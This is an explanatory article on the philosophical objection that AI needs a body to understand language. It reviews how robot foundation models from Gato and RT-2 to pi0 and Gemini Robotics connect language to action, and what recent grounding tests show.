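# Robot Foundation Models and the Embodiment Objection

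## What does the embodiment objection claim?

The embodiment objection is the claim that a system without senses or a body cannot understand what it says, cannot be conscious, or cannot become generally intelligent. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have raised it against computers for decades, and since about 2020 they have aimed it mostly at language models. Since then, engineers have also begun connecting language models to cameras and robot arms, which makes part of the objection testable.

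A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It learns about cups only from sentences that mention them. A vision-language model also takes images. One part of the network turns an image into lists of numbers, another part processes these alongside the words, and training on captioned images teaches the network to relate the two. A policy is the part of a robot's software that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy built on a vision-language model. It takes camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the cup" and outputs arm movements. Large models for controlling robots across many tasks are called robot foundation models.

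One model may have only read about cups, another may also have seen pictures of them, and a robot may have grasped a few thousand. The dispute is over what, if anything, changes from each case to the next.

### The argument and two ways out of it

The philosopher David Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, puts the objection as a short argument, which runs roughly as follows:

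1. Language models have no sensory capacities.
2. Nothing can genuinely think without sensory capacities.
3. So language models do not genuinely think.

The second premise has a long history. Aquinas held that nothing is in the intellect that was not previously in the senses, while Descartes thought the pure intellect could work without them. One way to resist the argument is to deny this premise, as Chalmers does. Like Descartes, he thinks some thought doesn't need the senses, and he argues that a being with no senses at all could still do arithmetic. The other way is to leave the second premise unchallenged and build a system for which the first is false. Anyone who connects a language model to a robot is doing this, intentionally or not.

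Adding a camera does not by itself settle whether the first premise is false, because that depends on what counts as a sense. Chalmers identifies three elements in the notion: input from outside, a certain kind of experience, and an analog format, in which the representation resembles what it represents. If input is enough, the text-only model already has a sense, its text channel, and the premise was false before anyone added a camera. If the format matters, the camera hardly helps, because standard image files are digital too. If experience matters, one has to know whether the model is conscious before one can say whether it sees.

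Most people who raise the embodiment objection mean something more specific than "senses." They disagree about what that is, so a robot could meet one person's objection but not another's.

### Words that lead only to other words

The best-known version of the objection concerns grounding, the connection between a system's symbols and the things in the world they are about. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything to the computer itself, rather than only to the people who read them. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary could follow entries to other entries forever without finding out what any of them is about. Harnad notes that even the whole of Chinese literature would not help.

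Harnad's solution starts from the senses. A system first forms analog copies of its sensory input, which let it tell one cup from another. It then reduces these copies to the features that distinguish cups from bowls and vases, and names whatever has those features. Once some names are grounded this way, the system can combine them to define others. Someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can recognise a zebra at first sight from the description "horse with stripes", so the new word is grounded through the old ones. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, estimates that about 1,000 words need direct grounding and that the rest of a dictionary can be defined from them.

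It is odd to use this argument against language models. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad originally aimed it at symbolic AI, which works by explicit rules, and that he thought the problem could be solved. He suggested using neural networks to learn the features that identify a cup. A language model is a neural network, but it learns from words, whereas Harnad's would have learned from sensory input. In his view, a language model therefore still connects words only to other words.

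In *Climbing towards NLU*, the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argue directly against language models. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is something a speaker can intend to communicate with it. Understanding means recovering i from e. A language model's training data contains only the e's. It is like one column of a two-column table. However long that column is, it doesn't show how its entries match those in the other.

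Their illustration is an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to predict the replies. It can keep up small talk. When one islander describes how to build a coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because that reply followed similar messages before. But when she is running from a bear with a couple of sticks in her hand and asks what she can make from them, it cannot give a useful answer. The octopus has never seen a stick and could not pick one out from other objects, and the same is true of the text-only model and cups.

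Many researchers reject the embodiment objection. *Understanding AI* (2024) treats grounding as a matter of degree, with functional, social and causal forms, and concludes that language models already understand in an elementary sense. The field "remains deeply divided", according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

Bender and Koller's argument requires surprisingly little of a robot model. They reserve the term "language model" for systems trained only to predict strings, and they grant that a system could learn meaning from text together with grounding data, to the extent that the data reflects what speakers intend. Text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs would not be enough, because nothing links the words to the pictures, but captions provide that link. So a vision-language model that can point to the cup on a cluttered table already falls outside their argument as stated,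 and a robot that fetches the right cup does so more clearly. They would probably still want the training to include interaction with people. They observe that children learn words from someone who is attending to the same thing, and that Dutch children who watch German television do not pick up German from it.

Harnad sets a much higher standard, the Total Turing Test, in which a machine has to match a person in dealing with objects as well as in conversation. Eyesight is not essential, since he counts Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind but could touch and move, as fully grounded. But he rejects the design on which VLAs rest. He sees giving a finished language model "a camera, wheels and arms" as an attempt to ground words from the top down, and he expects at best a toy competence with the few things someone has connected to the model. He reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio disagreed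 and thought the methods behind text-only models could extend to sensing and eventually to movement.

Harnad's own test may not support his view on the order of learning. That test, from his 1990 paper, is whether a system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. A robot that learned the word "cup" from text and only later learned to recognize cups would pass, provided it really had the ability at human scale. His rejection of top-down grounding then looks more like a prediction that no such robot will pass, which a robot with cameras and arms could in principle prove wrong.

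### Concepts that come from handling things

Knowing what a cup is takes much more than being able to recognise one. In *Word meaning in minds and machines*, the psychologists Lake and Murphy (2020) list five things that word meanings must support: describing what one sees, choosing words to suit one's goals, following instructions, understanding new combinations of words, and changing one's beliefs on being told something. Linking words to pictures covers only part of this. An image classifier they tested had learned what umbrellas look like but nothing about their use. It recognised ordinary umbrellas easily, but when shown photographs of animals sheltering under leaves and flowers, it gave "umbrella" a median rank of 181st out of 1,000 labels.

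These critics also argue that a robot body would not fix this on its own. To carry out "Pick up the knife", a system needs to represent a knife's parts and functions in enough detail to guide the hand. For a cup, it needs to represent where the handle is, which way up the cup goes, and that a full cup has to stay level. The classifier is an old system, so its failure is weak evidence about current models, but it shows the kind of test these critics have in mind.

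The psychologist Arthur Glenberg and a co-author, writing in The Conversation, make a similar point with affordances, J. J. Gibson's term for what an object allows a body to do with it. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, preferred a stone to a paper map for fanning coals. Its successor GPT-4, which had trained on images too, got that one right. But it also answered that a cup with the bottom cut off would hold water better than a light bulb with the bottom cut off. (The bulb, turned over, is a small glass bowl.)

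Some roboticists hold that the body is part of what thinking consists of, a stronger claim than Lake and Murphy's, which is only that concepts must connect to action. Hoffmann and Pfeifer (2018), in *Robots as powerful allies for the study of embodied cognition*, use a cup as their example. An agent sees the cup, reaches for it and feels it in the hand, and over many rounds it learns which movement leads to which sensation. If the shape of the arm changes, the same motor signal no longer ends in a grasp, so what the agent has learned about cups is partly knowledge of its own arm. Hoffmann and Pfeifer quote the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who built insect-like robots out of layers of simple links from sensors to motors. Brooks concluded in 1991 that at this level an internal model gets in the way, and that it is "better to use the world as its own model".

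To answer this version, a robot would have to show that handling cups gave it something that reading about them had not. Correct answers to questions about cups are weak evidence, because a text-only model may have learned them from the large amount people have written on the subject. Better evidence would be skill that carries over to new cases, such as finding something on a shelf of odd objects that could serve as a cup, or loosening the grip on a paper cup. Researchers would also want to compare the model with itself before it had any robot training. A robot with cameras and arms has the right equipment for these tests and could in principle pass them. However, it would acquire a concept of cups that suits its own gripper. If understanding "cup" as people do requires a hand that hot tea can scald, a robot with a metal gripper lacks that understanding for reasons that have little to do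 with skill.

### A body with needs of its own

Enactivists, who see the mind as part of the activity by which an organism keeps itself going, hold that things have meaning only for a being with something at stake. A cup, for example, has meaning for a creature that gets thirsty and needs to drink. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio reaches a similar view from biology, tracing feeling, and with it the conscious mind, to the body's regulation of its own internal state. Glenberg and his co-author partly share this view, since they doubt that a model without humanlike "purposes and ways of life" will understand language as people do. Lake and Murphy raise the milder worry that the models they reviewed had no wishes behind their words, such as the wish for a cup that leads a person to ask for one.

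Cameras and arms cannot answer this objection even in principle, because they deal with the outside world. On this view, robots lack internal embodiment, the sensing and regulating of one's own bodily states, such as hunger or temperature. Engineers could build some of this into a robot. For example, a robot can monitor its battery and interrupt a task to recharge. The word "charger" might then play a role for the robot a little like the one "cup" plays for a thirsty person.

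Whether that would be enough depends on how strictly one reads the claim. If it requires only that a system regulate the conditions it needs to keep working, a robot could qualify, and researchers could check whether those conditions shape what it says and does. If the claim is that only living things have needs, no current robot qualifies, however it behaves. This stricter reading may be right, but robotics cannot test it.

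### Intelligence and the physical world

The remaining version concerns ability rather than meaning. Its proponents think a system cannot reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) without dealing with the physical world. AGI means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks or, on some definitions, across physical ones too. In his 1991 papers, Brooks argued that AI research should be built on mobile robots. The philosopher Jacob Browning and the AI researcher Yann LeCun wrote in 2022, in a passage that Chalmers quotes, that a language model's knowledge "begins and ends with more words" and that its common sense is "skin deep". Such a model can generate the sentence "cups break when they fall", but proponents suspect it will make mistakes as soon as a situation differs from what people have written down.

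Brooks's recent claims are narrower. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks (2025) predicts that today's humanoid robots will not become dexterous, however much investors spend on training them. Fortune (2026) reports his view that humanoids as all-purpose assistants are "pure fantasy thinking", and stresses the complexity of touch, noting that the human hand has about 17,000 receptors. This claim is about hands, so it could be entirely true even if a model matched people at everything they do at a desk.

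A robot could answer the broader claim by finding the cups in a kitchen it had never seen, washing them without breaking any, and putting the cracked one aside. Cameras and arms could be enough in principle, though if Brooks is right about touch, the hands would also have to feel. But this version of the claim could also be refuted without a robot. If a system that never had a body matched people across intellectual tasks, the claim would be false under the definition of AGI that leaves out physical tasks. Under the definition that includes them, the claim is close to true by stipulation, since washing a cup requires some sort of body. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, takes a middle position by proposing operating systems and databases as real environments in which an agent can act, at much lower cost than a robot.

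### Why understanding, consciousness and AGI are different questions

Understanding, consciousness and general intelligence are different things, though they are easy to conflate because people have all three. For most of these writers, whether a system understands "cup" depends on how the word connects to cups and to what speakers mean by it. Whether it is conscious depends on whether it has experiences, such as feeling warmth when a robot closes its hand on a warm cup. General intelligence is a matter of how much the system can do.

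Whether a system feels anything and whether it is an AGI are separate questions. A dog presumably feels thirst, but it has no word for its bowl and would not count as an AGI. A robot might find, name and fill cups without error and feel nothing. Harnad acknowledged in 1990 that a system might perform well without grounding. He wrote that grounding is, strictly speaking, a problem for people who want to model the mind, and that AI engineers would have no reason to ask for more if ungrounded symbols did everything they wanted.

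Harnad wrote that there would be "no guarantee" that even a system that passed his tests had captured subjective meaning. By 2024, however, he was describing understanding as a state that is both grounded and felt. In that sense of the word, a robot could pass every test of grounding, and whether it understands would remain unknown until someone established whether it feels.

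## How do Gato, PaLM-E, RT-2 and later models connect language to a robot?

Most robot foundation models learn language first and are connected to a body afterwards, which is the order Harnad objects to. Engineers start with a network already trained on text and images from the web, then look for a way to turn its output into movement. They do this because robot data is scarce. The best language and vision-language models learn from billions of tokens and images, and Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) thought it unlikely, in *RT-2*, that robot data would reach that scale in the near future.

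Engineers mainly want what a model learns from language to help it control a robot. A model that has read about cups should need less training to pick them up. The embodiment objection is mostly about the reverse effect. If handling cups is part of knowing what "cup" means, robot training should improve what a model knows about cups, even when it is only answering questions about them. There is good evidence that language training helps models control robots, but very little evidence of the reverse.

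### Gato

DeepMind's Gato, from May 2022, is an exception to the usual order. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed and colleagues (2022) trained one network from scratch on text, images, video games and robot control together. The network predicts one token at a time, like a language model, so they turned all this data into tokens. They cut images into small square patches and rounded each joint reading or motor command to one of 1,024 values. To control an arm, the network receives the latest camera image and joint readings, predicts the tokens of the next command, and then receives a new image after the arm moves.

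Gato was small even for its time, with 1.2 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It learned 604 tasks, including captioning photographs, playing Atari games and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. It succeeded in about 50% of attempts to stack blocks with shapes that were not in its training data, compared with 49% for an earlier model built for stacking.

That result is impressive for a network that also plays Atari, but it is weak evidence that training on some tasks improved performance on others. Gato used the same parameters for language and action, so learning either could in principle have helped with the other. If Gato had learned much about blocks from text, one would expect a bigger lead over a model trained without any text.

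### PaLM-E: images in, text out

In March 2023, Google published PaLM-E, which was built on PaLM, an already trained language model. Some earlier robot planners had also used such a model, but gave it only text. Driess, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *PaLM-E*, considered text alone insufficient for tasks that depend on how objects are arranged. For example, the sentence "There is a cup on the table" omits most of what a robot needs to know about the cup's position.

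Their solution uses a step that every language model already performs. Before a language model processes a token, it looks up an embedding for it, a long list of numbers that stands for that token inside the network. PaLM has 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary and an embedding for each. PaLM-E adds encoders, which are smaller networks that convert an image or a set of measurements into lists of the same length. The input at position i is then

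xᵢ = γ(wᵢ), if position i holds a text token wᵢ

xᵢ = φⱼ(Oⱼ)ᵢ, if position i holds part of an observation Oⱼ

Here γ is the ordinary lookup that turns each word into an embedding, and φⱼ is the encoder for observation j. In the question "What is next to the cup in this photo?", γ embeds each word, and φ turns the photo into several embeddings, which take up several positions in the sentence. The network then processes all the embeddings in the same way.

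PaLM-E works from the photo's embeddings rather than a caption. These don't have to match the embeddings of any word, so the model can use details of the scene that nobody has put into words. Driess and colleagues also tried feeding in direct measurements, such as each object's position, size and colour. Their largest version combined the 540-billion-parameter PaLM with a 22-billion-parameter image encoder, for a total of 562 billion parameters.

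PaLM-E's output, however, is still only text. Given a task, it writes a step such as "pick up the sponge", and a separate low-level policy moves the arm, computing how far to move the hand and how tightly to close it. Each step has to come from the small set of skills these policies already have. They can follow short commands but cannot manage long tasks or complicated instructions. PaLM-E receives a new camera image after each step and can change the plan if, for example, the sponge has ended up on the floor.

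PaLM-E transferred knowledge from language and images to robot planning. The vision-language models of the time could not solve the robot problems without further training. A model trained on web data and data from several robots together did better than models trained on single tasks. In one test with only about 1% of the available planning examples, adding the full mixture of other data roughly doubled the success rate of the 12-billion-parameter version. Driess and colleagues present this kind of transfer as an advance on Gato.

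Training PaLM-E on images and robot data mainly harmed its measured language performance. Training a network on new material can overwrite what it learned before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The smallest PaLM-E, with 12 billion parameters, lost 87.3% of its original performance on tasks that require generating text, while the largest lost 3.9%. Robot data made up less than a tenth of the training mixture, so much of the loss may have come from the images.

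The result for the largest model shows that a language model can learn to direct a robot and still talk almost as well as before. This is sometimes taken as good news for embodiment, and in a limited sense it is. But the embodiment objection would predict some improvement, at least in talk about physical things. General language benchmarks, which include trivia questions, are poorly suited to measuring that improvement.

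### RT-2: movements as tokens

In systems like PaLM-E, a separate part moves the arm, and it gains nothing from what the language model learned on the web. RT-2, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2023, removes this division by having the vision-language model produce the movement commands itself. Brohan and colleagues introduced the term "vision-language-action model" for this kind of model. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, calls RT-2 the "GPT-3 moment" of robotics, after the language model that first handled a wide range of tasks without separate training for each.

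RT-2 describes each movement with eight whole numbers. Three give the change in the hand's position, three give the change in its rotation, one gives how far the gripper opens, and one signals that the task is finished. Each quantity except the finish signal has a fixed range divided into 256 equal bins.

Suppose the range for sideways movement runs from −0.1 to 0.1 metres. Each of the 256 bins is then about 0.78 millimetres wide. A movement of 0.03 metres is 0.13 metres above the bottom of the range, or 166.4 bin widths, so it falls in bin 166, counting from zero. To carry out the movement, the robot's software converts 166 back into the middle of that bin, so the rounding error is at most about 0.4 millimetres.

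Each bin number then needs a token. One of the two vision-language models that Brohan and colleagues used already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000, so they represented bin 166 with the token for "166", which the model had already learned from ordinary text. For the other model, they reassigned its 256 least-used tokens to the bins. When the prompt asks for a robot action, the software allows only the action tokens, so the model cannot answer with a sentence instead.

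The movement data came from 13 robots that had spent 17 months in an office kitchen, and every demonstration had a written instruction attached. Brohan and colleagues kept training the model on web images and text alongside this data. They found that the resulting policies coped better with new situations than policies trained on the robot data alone.

They then ran about 6,000 trials on real robots. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, RT-2 succeeded about twice as often as RT-1, a much smaller predecessor that had learned from the same robot data. On instructions that required knowledge missing from that data, such as putting an object on a particular number or icon, RT-2's best version succeeded more than three times as often as RT-1. When the researchers had RT-2 write out its reasoning first, it could also pick a rock to use as a hammer and an energy drink for someone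 who was tired.

These are real gains, and they came from the web. But Brohan and colleagues write that the model's physical skills remained limited to the kinds in the robot data. For example, choosing the rock took some knowledge of hammers, but lifting it took only the kind of grasp that the robots had practised on cans and other kitchen objects. Hammering a nail would have been a new motion, which text about hammers did not supply.

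RT-2 uses the same parameters for words and movements, so robot training could have changed what it had learned about objects. The trials measured only how well the robot followed instructions. They show that training on language improved the robot's actions, but leave open whether robot training taught the model anything more about objects.

### Flow matching: from bins to smooth movement

Writing movements as tokens is slow because the model produces them one after another. The largest RT-2 model, with 55 billion parameters, ran in a data centre and updated the robot's command one to three times a second. That is fast enough to pick up a can from a table but too slow to catch one that is slipping. Most later designs add a separate module that produces a stretch of movement at once, as continuous values.

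One of the first was π0 (pronounced "pi-zero"), which the startup Physical Intelligence introduced in October 2024. According to *Robots Need More than VLA and World Models* (2026), π0 builds on a trained vision-language model to make use of the knowledge that model gained from the web, and it generates movement with flow matching. Flow matching trains a network to turn random numbers into realistic data in small steps.

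Let a be a stretch of movement from a demonstration, and o what the robot saw, sensed and was told at the time. Let ε be a set of random numbers of the same size as a. Training blends the two in proportions that depend on a number t between 0 and 1:

zₜ = t·a + (1 − t)·ε

At t = 0 the blend is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the recorded movement. The network v receives the blend, along with t and o, and has to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the movement, which is a − ε. Training adjusts it to make the average of this error as small as possible:

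‖v(zₜ, t, o) − (a − ε)‖²

When the robot has to act, there is no recorded movement to copy. The software draws new random numbers z and repeatedly shifts them a little in the direction that the network predicts:

z ← z + Δ·v(z, t, o)

With Δ = 0.1, t goes from 0 to 1 in ten steps. If the movement is again 0.03 metres and the noise is −0.05, the right direction is 0.03 − (−0.05) = 0.08. Ten steps of 0.008 then lead from −0.05 to 0.03, without rounding to a bin.

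Starting from noise also lets the model learn more than one way to do a task. Suppose the robot reaches around a cup on the left in half the demonstrations and on the right in the other half. A network that outputs a single best guess may average the two, and the robot will knock the cup over. With flow matching, some starting values lead to the left path and others to the right.

Physical Intelligence's next model, π0.5 (2025), also produces a short instruction in words, such as "pick up the plate", before it generates the movement. NVIDIA's GR00T N1, the first in a series of models for humanoid robots, is similarly divided. A vision-language module interprets the scene and the instruction, and a second module, also trained by flow matching, generates the motor commands in real time.

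In all of these, the movement module takes the vision-language model's internal representations as input. During training, error signals can also pass back from the movement module, so that mistakes in movement change the vision-language model. This is the most obvious route by which a robot's experience could reach its concepts. Physical Intelligence reported in 2025 that signals from a newly added movement module damaged what the model had learned from the web, and its engineers began blocking them. They still trained the vision-language model on robot data by having it predict movements as tokens, but they were trying to protect its existing knowledge from the effects of robot training as much as to add to it.

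### What changed in 2026

Google DeepMind's newest robot models again separate planning from movement, much as PaLM-E did. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presented the planner in July (ER stands for embodied reasoning). The planner monitors the room, works out the steps and checks whether each has succeeded, over tasks that last several minutes, while a VLA controls the movement. Unlike the lower-level controller in PaLM-E, the VLA also draws on web knowledge.

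The larger change is that one model can control more bodies. DeepMind used the same trained copy of its VLA, Gemini Robotics 2, on a humanoid with two different kinds of hand and on a two-armed robot with a gripper, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, writes that a smaller version that runs on the robot itself can adapt to a new two-armed robot within hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples, even when the new robot has a very different shape and different sensors.

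Physical Intelligence has reported a similar result. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) recounts how the company's π0.7 model folded clothes with two industrial arms. The model had trained on those arms for other tasks, but it had learned to fold only on much smaller, hobby-grade ones.

Some of what π0.7 learned about folding carried over from one body to another, so it evidently did not depend on the arm that had done the folding. This poses a difficulty for the view that what an agent learns about cups is partly knowledge of its own arm. Hoffmann and Pfeifer could reply that the model still needed practice with the second arm, and that two pairs of robot arms are much more alike than a gripper and a human hand.

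DeepMind followed with Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced improvements in dexterity, reliability and safety. Google DeepMind's product page, also titled *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, lists tying knots and screwing in a light bulb among the model's skills. The company also claims "human-level dexterity" with complex robot hands, which it still described as a goal in July.

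"Whole-body control" can be split between a VLA and a separate controller, as in the system described in *CLIFT* (2026), which adapts DeepMind's on-device model to humanoids. The VLA sets target angles for the arms and hands, and a speed and direction for the lower body. It plans 1.6 seconds of movement at a time and does not plan again until the robot has carried it out. The separate controller, which learned by trial and error, turns the VLA's targets into commands for every joint and keeps the robot upright, so the model that processes language plays no part in balance.

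Developers are also making more use of their robots' attempts at tasks to improve the models. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) opens the company's latest models to other firms, which can train them further for their own machines. One partner uses them in a wheel loader that fills dump trucks. People collect demonstrations, train the model, test it on the robot, and use its failures to decide what to demonstrate next. Physical Intelligence had gone further in late 2025 with π*0.6, a model trained partly on the robot's own attempts and how well they turned out.

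Other models learn to predict what the camera will see, generating future video frames together with the robot's movements. *Robots Need More than VLA and World Models* calls them world-action models and gives DreamZero, from researchers at NVIDIA, as an example. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists several others, including Cosmos Policy, which adapts a video model to control a robot. Predicting video does not require a record of motor commands, so these models can also learn from footage of people, which is far more plentiful than footage of robots.

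World-action models come closer than RT-2 to what Hoffmann and Pfeifer describe, because they learn how a movement changes what the robot sees. Such a model can learn that a cup tips when a finger pushes its rim, even if no one has written that down. But language enters mainly as the instruction, and better predictions of how cups tip need not change how the system would describe them.

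## What do tests show about grounding and bodily skill?

A robot that brings a cup when asked for one may have connected the word to the object, or it may have learned that people in a particular kitchen always want the cup. A success rate doesn't distinguish between the two. Researchers have therefore begun to change the words, move the objects or delete the instruction, and watch what the robot does.

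### Do the robot's actions depend on the words?

VLAs depend on their instructions less than one might expect. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested three VLAs on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. π0.5 completed 96.9% of the tasks with instructions and 51.7% without them. Without instructions, OpenVLA-OFT completed 69.1% and π0 completed 18.5%. But every model's success without instructions fell to about 10% or less on a group of tasks that share a single scene, where only the instructions distinguish one task from another.

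The robots do badly when an instruction conflicts with what they were trained to do in a scene. When Fang and colleagues gave π0.5 new instructions in familiar scenes, it followed them 13.2% of the time and did the old task 60.9% of the time. For example, a robot that had practised only with the cup might pick up the cup when asked for the plate.

This doesn't mean the words have no effect. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked for their effect inside π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They sampled 10,000 steps from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and corrupted the instructions in five ways:

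- replacing a noun or verb with a synonym
- replacing it with a more general word, such as "fruit" for "apple"
- reversing a direction, so that "left" became "right"
- naming an object that was not in the scene
- deleting the whole instruction

They then estimated how much the error in the predicted movement would change if one layer of the network behaved as it had under the original wording. A large change means the layer carries information from the instruction that affects the predicted movement.

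Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and to missing instructions, but little to instructions that named an absent object. GR00T N1.7 reacted to an absent object almost exactly as it did to a synonym. This is strange for a system that understands its instructions, because a synonym should not change its behavior and a request for something that isn't there should change it a great deal. The pattern may be partly due to LIBERO's scenes, which are so simple that a robot can often guess the task from the picture.

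The π0.5 results are less reliable than the GR00T ones. Wulff and Cangelosi relied mainly on a fast approximation, which they checked against the exact method on some layers. The two methods agreed closely for GR00T N1.7 (a correlation of 0.95) but hardly at all for π0.5 (0.09).

For both models, Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration. If "left" became "right" in the instruction and the model correctly planned to move right, that counted as an error, just as a random movement would have. As they point out, their results show that language influences the action, but not that the model interprets the language correctly.

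A word can strongly affect what a model does even if the model has learned the wrong meaning for it. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a test of an earlier version, GR00T N1.6, with new combinations of colour and position. The model was right 100% of the time when the instruction gave a position, but only 5% when it gave a colour. A model that ignored the colour word would have scored about 50%. GR00T N1.6 had apparently learned to move down on the word "red", wherever the red object was. So the word was connected to something outside the text, but to a movement rather than to red things.

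In the most informative test, from November, Zhang, Li and colleagues (*Seeing Is Not Reaching*, 2026) swapped the requested object with another and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the six VLAs almost always went to the place where the object had been during training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether π0.5 had failed to find the object or had found it and gone elsewhere. They examined the network's attention, which indicates what parts of the input it draws on as it processes a word. When the object moved, attention from its name moved with it. They then blocked two routes by which the instruction can affect the arm, one through the image and one directly from the words to the movement. By a stricter count, π0.5 normally reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the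 route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64.

So π0.5 does have a link between a word and the thing it names that guides the arm, but a memorised association between the word and a place often overrides it. Zhang and colleagues partly corrected this without further training by strengthening the link and suppressing the association. Success with moved objects rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. This is better evidence of grounding than any number of successes in familiar scenes, because the robot can succeed there without the link. With the link blocked, it still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts when nothing had moved.

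*What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the wider literature. It audits 105 papers on robots and other agents that use language, and warns that "task success is not language attribution". In one system, for example, changing only the module that generates movement substantially changed the success rate, although the vision-language part stayed the same.

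In 81.0% of the audited papers, a comparison separated the claimed contribution of language from its main rival explanation, which is a better result than that warning might suggest. Only 28.6% showed an agent using the observed outcome of an action to change a later attempt. Guo and colleagues chose papers in which they could trace what language did, so these percentages are not estimates for the whole field. The second figure still matters for the embodiment objection, because Hoffmann and Pfeifer think an agent learns about cups by acting, seeing the result and trying again.

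### Does seeing or acting improve a model's grasp of words?

The tests so far concern whether a robot uses what it knows about words. The embodiment objection also predicts that seeing and handling things adds to that knowledge. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, tested whether seeing does. They gave 30 text-only and vision-language models more than 1,700 questions about sensory knowledge, all in words. Some checked whether a model represents "small" as closer to "little" than to "big". The other 1,400 were multiple-choice questions, such as which fruit has the roughest skin.

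Comparing a vision-language model with the text-only model its developers built it from helps show what adding vision changes. Across four such pairs, the models with vision scored on average only 2.32 percentage points higher on the multiple-choice questions, and they did about as well or worse on the word comparisons. The best model overall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 69% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, while people answered 86%. These models are old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do, but the small difference within pairs is still informative.

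The models did worst on questions about sight, which is surprising because it was the only sense any of them had. On questions about sound, touch, taste and smell, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92% and people scored 88%. Many of the visual questions required imagining a shape being rotated or cut. One was which way the bottom half of a 3 opens when the numeral is cut in half horizontally. The correct answer is left, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "up". Training on captioned photographs gives little practice at this. Further training on the benchmark's own questions raised GPT-4o mini's score from 58% to 79% but did not noticeably help the Qwen2 models.

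A sceptic could reply that knowing pineapples are rough is different from knowing what roughness is. That may be true, but a written quiz can't settle it. The results do count against the idea that adding pictures alone will greatly improve a model's answers about the physical world.

The part about acting is harder to test. Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Reconstruction*, started from 27,271 recordings of people steering a robot arm, each with a written instruction. They trained classifiers to guess the verb, such as "push" or "fold", from the arm's movement, from the first and last camera images, or from both. They measured what each source revealed about the verb in bits, using the formula

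I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the verb Y before the classifier receives X, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Adding the movement to the images gave 0.059 bits more information about the verb, while adding the images to the movement gave 0.282 bits more. "Move" and "put" accounted for about two-thirds of the movement's contribution. The movement added essentially nothing for "fold", since the images show that the cloth has become folded. Even the small amount of information that the movement added does not necessarily require a body. The two images showed only the start and end of the action, and a video of the whole action would also have shown how the arm moved.

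The same researchers then used language to improve the robot's movements by training new movement tokens from which a language model could recover the instruction. A robot model using these tokens succeeded in 71.9% of simulated trials, compared with 42.7% for otherwise identical tokens trained without language. The gain is large, but it shows language improving action, which was already well supported. The researchers did not aim to improve the model's grasp of verbs.

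Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing models before and after robot training. π0, π0.5 and a related model, π0-FAST, all started from the same vision-language model. In that model, attention from an object's name followed the object when it moved. Robot training roughly preserved this in π0.5 and removed it in the other two. Attention is a crude measure of understanding, and the comparison covered only nine objects. Still, together with PaLM-E's loss of language ability, it suggests that, for now, keeping a model's understanding of words intact through robot training is a good result.

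### How much bodily skill does a model have without robot training?

If bodily skill could be learned from text and images alone, a general-purpose model should be able to control a robot without robot training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this in *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) by connecting twelve general-purpose models to several robots, most of them simulated. In one test, a model had to steer an arm through kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. After every movement, the model received camera images and readings from the gripper's force sensors, and it replied with seven numbers specifying the next movement.

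Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%, and Claude Mythos Preview had the highest. Newer models often reached the right object, and some grasped it, but they rarely finished the task. Controlling a humanoid was even harder. No model got it to stand up from a collapsed position, although newer models were better at keeping it balanced if it started upright.

Berman and colleagues paused the simulator for the legged robots while the model computed its next command. Controlling these robots directly in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but the models produced one every few seconds. The humanoid results therefore show what the models could do with unlimited time to compute each command. The arm, which cannot fall over, ran without pauses.

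The models did much better when they supervised a policy already trained to move the robot than when they controlled the robot directly. In the arm tasks, a VLA called MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the general-purpose model could accept, change or replace it. But on familiar tasks every supervisor did worse than MolmoAct alone, so most of the skill evidently came from MolmoAct. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all, Mythos Preview completed a significant share. A general-purpose model can apparently help when a robot's learned behavior fails, the same situation in which the VLAs did badly in the LIBERO tests.

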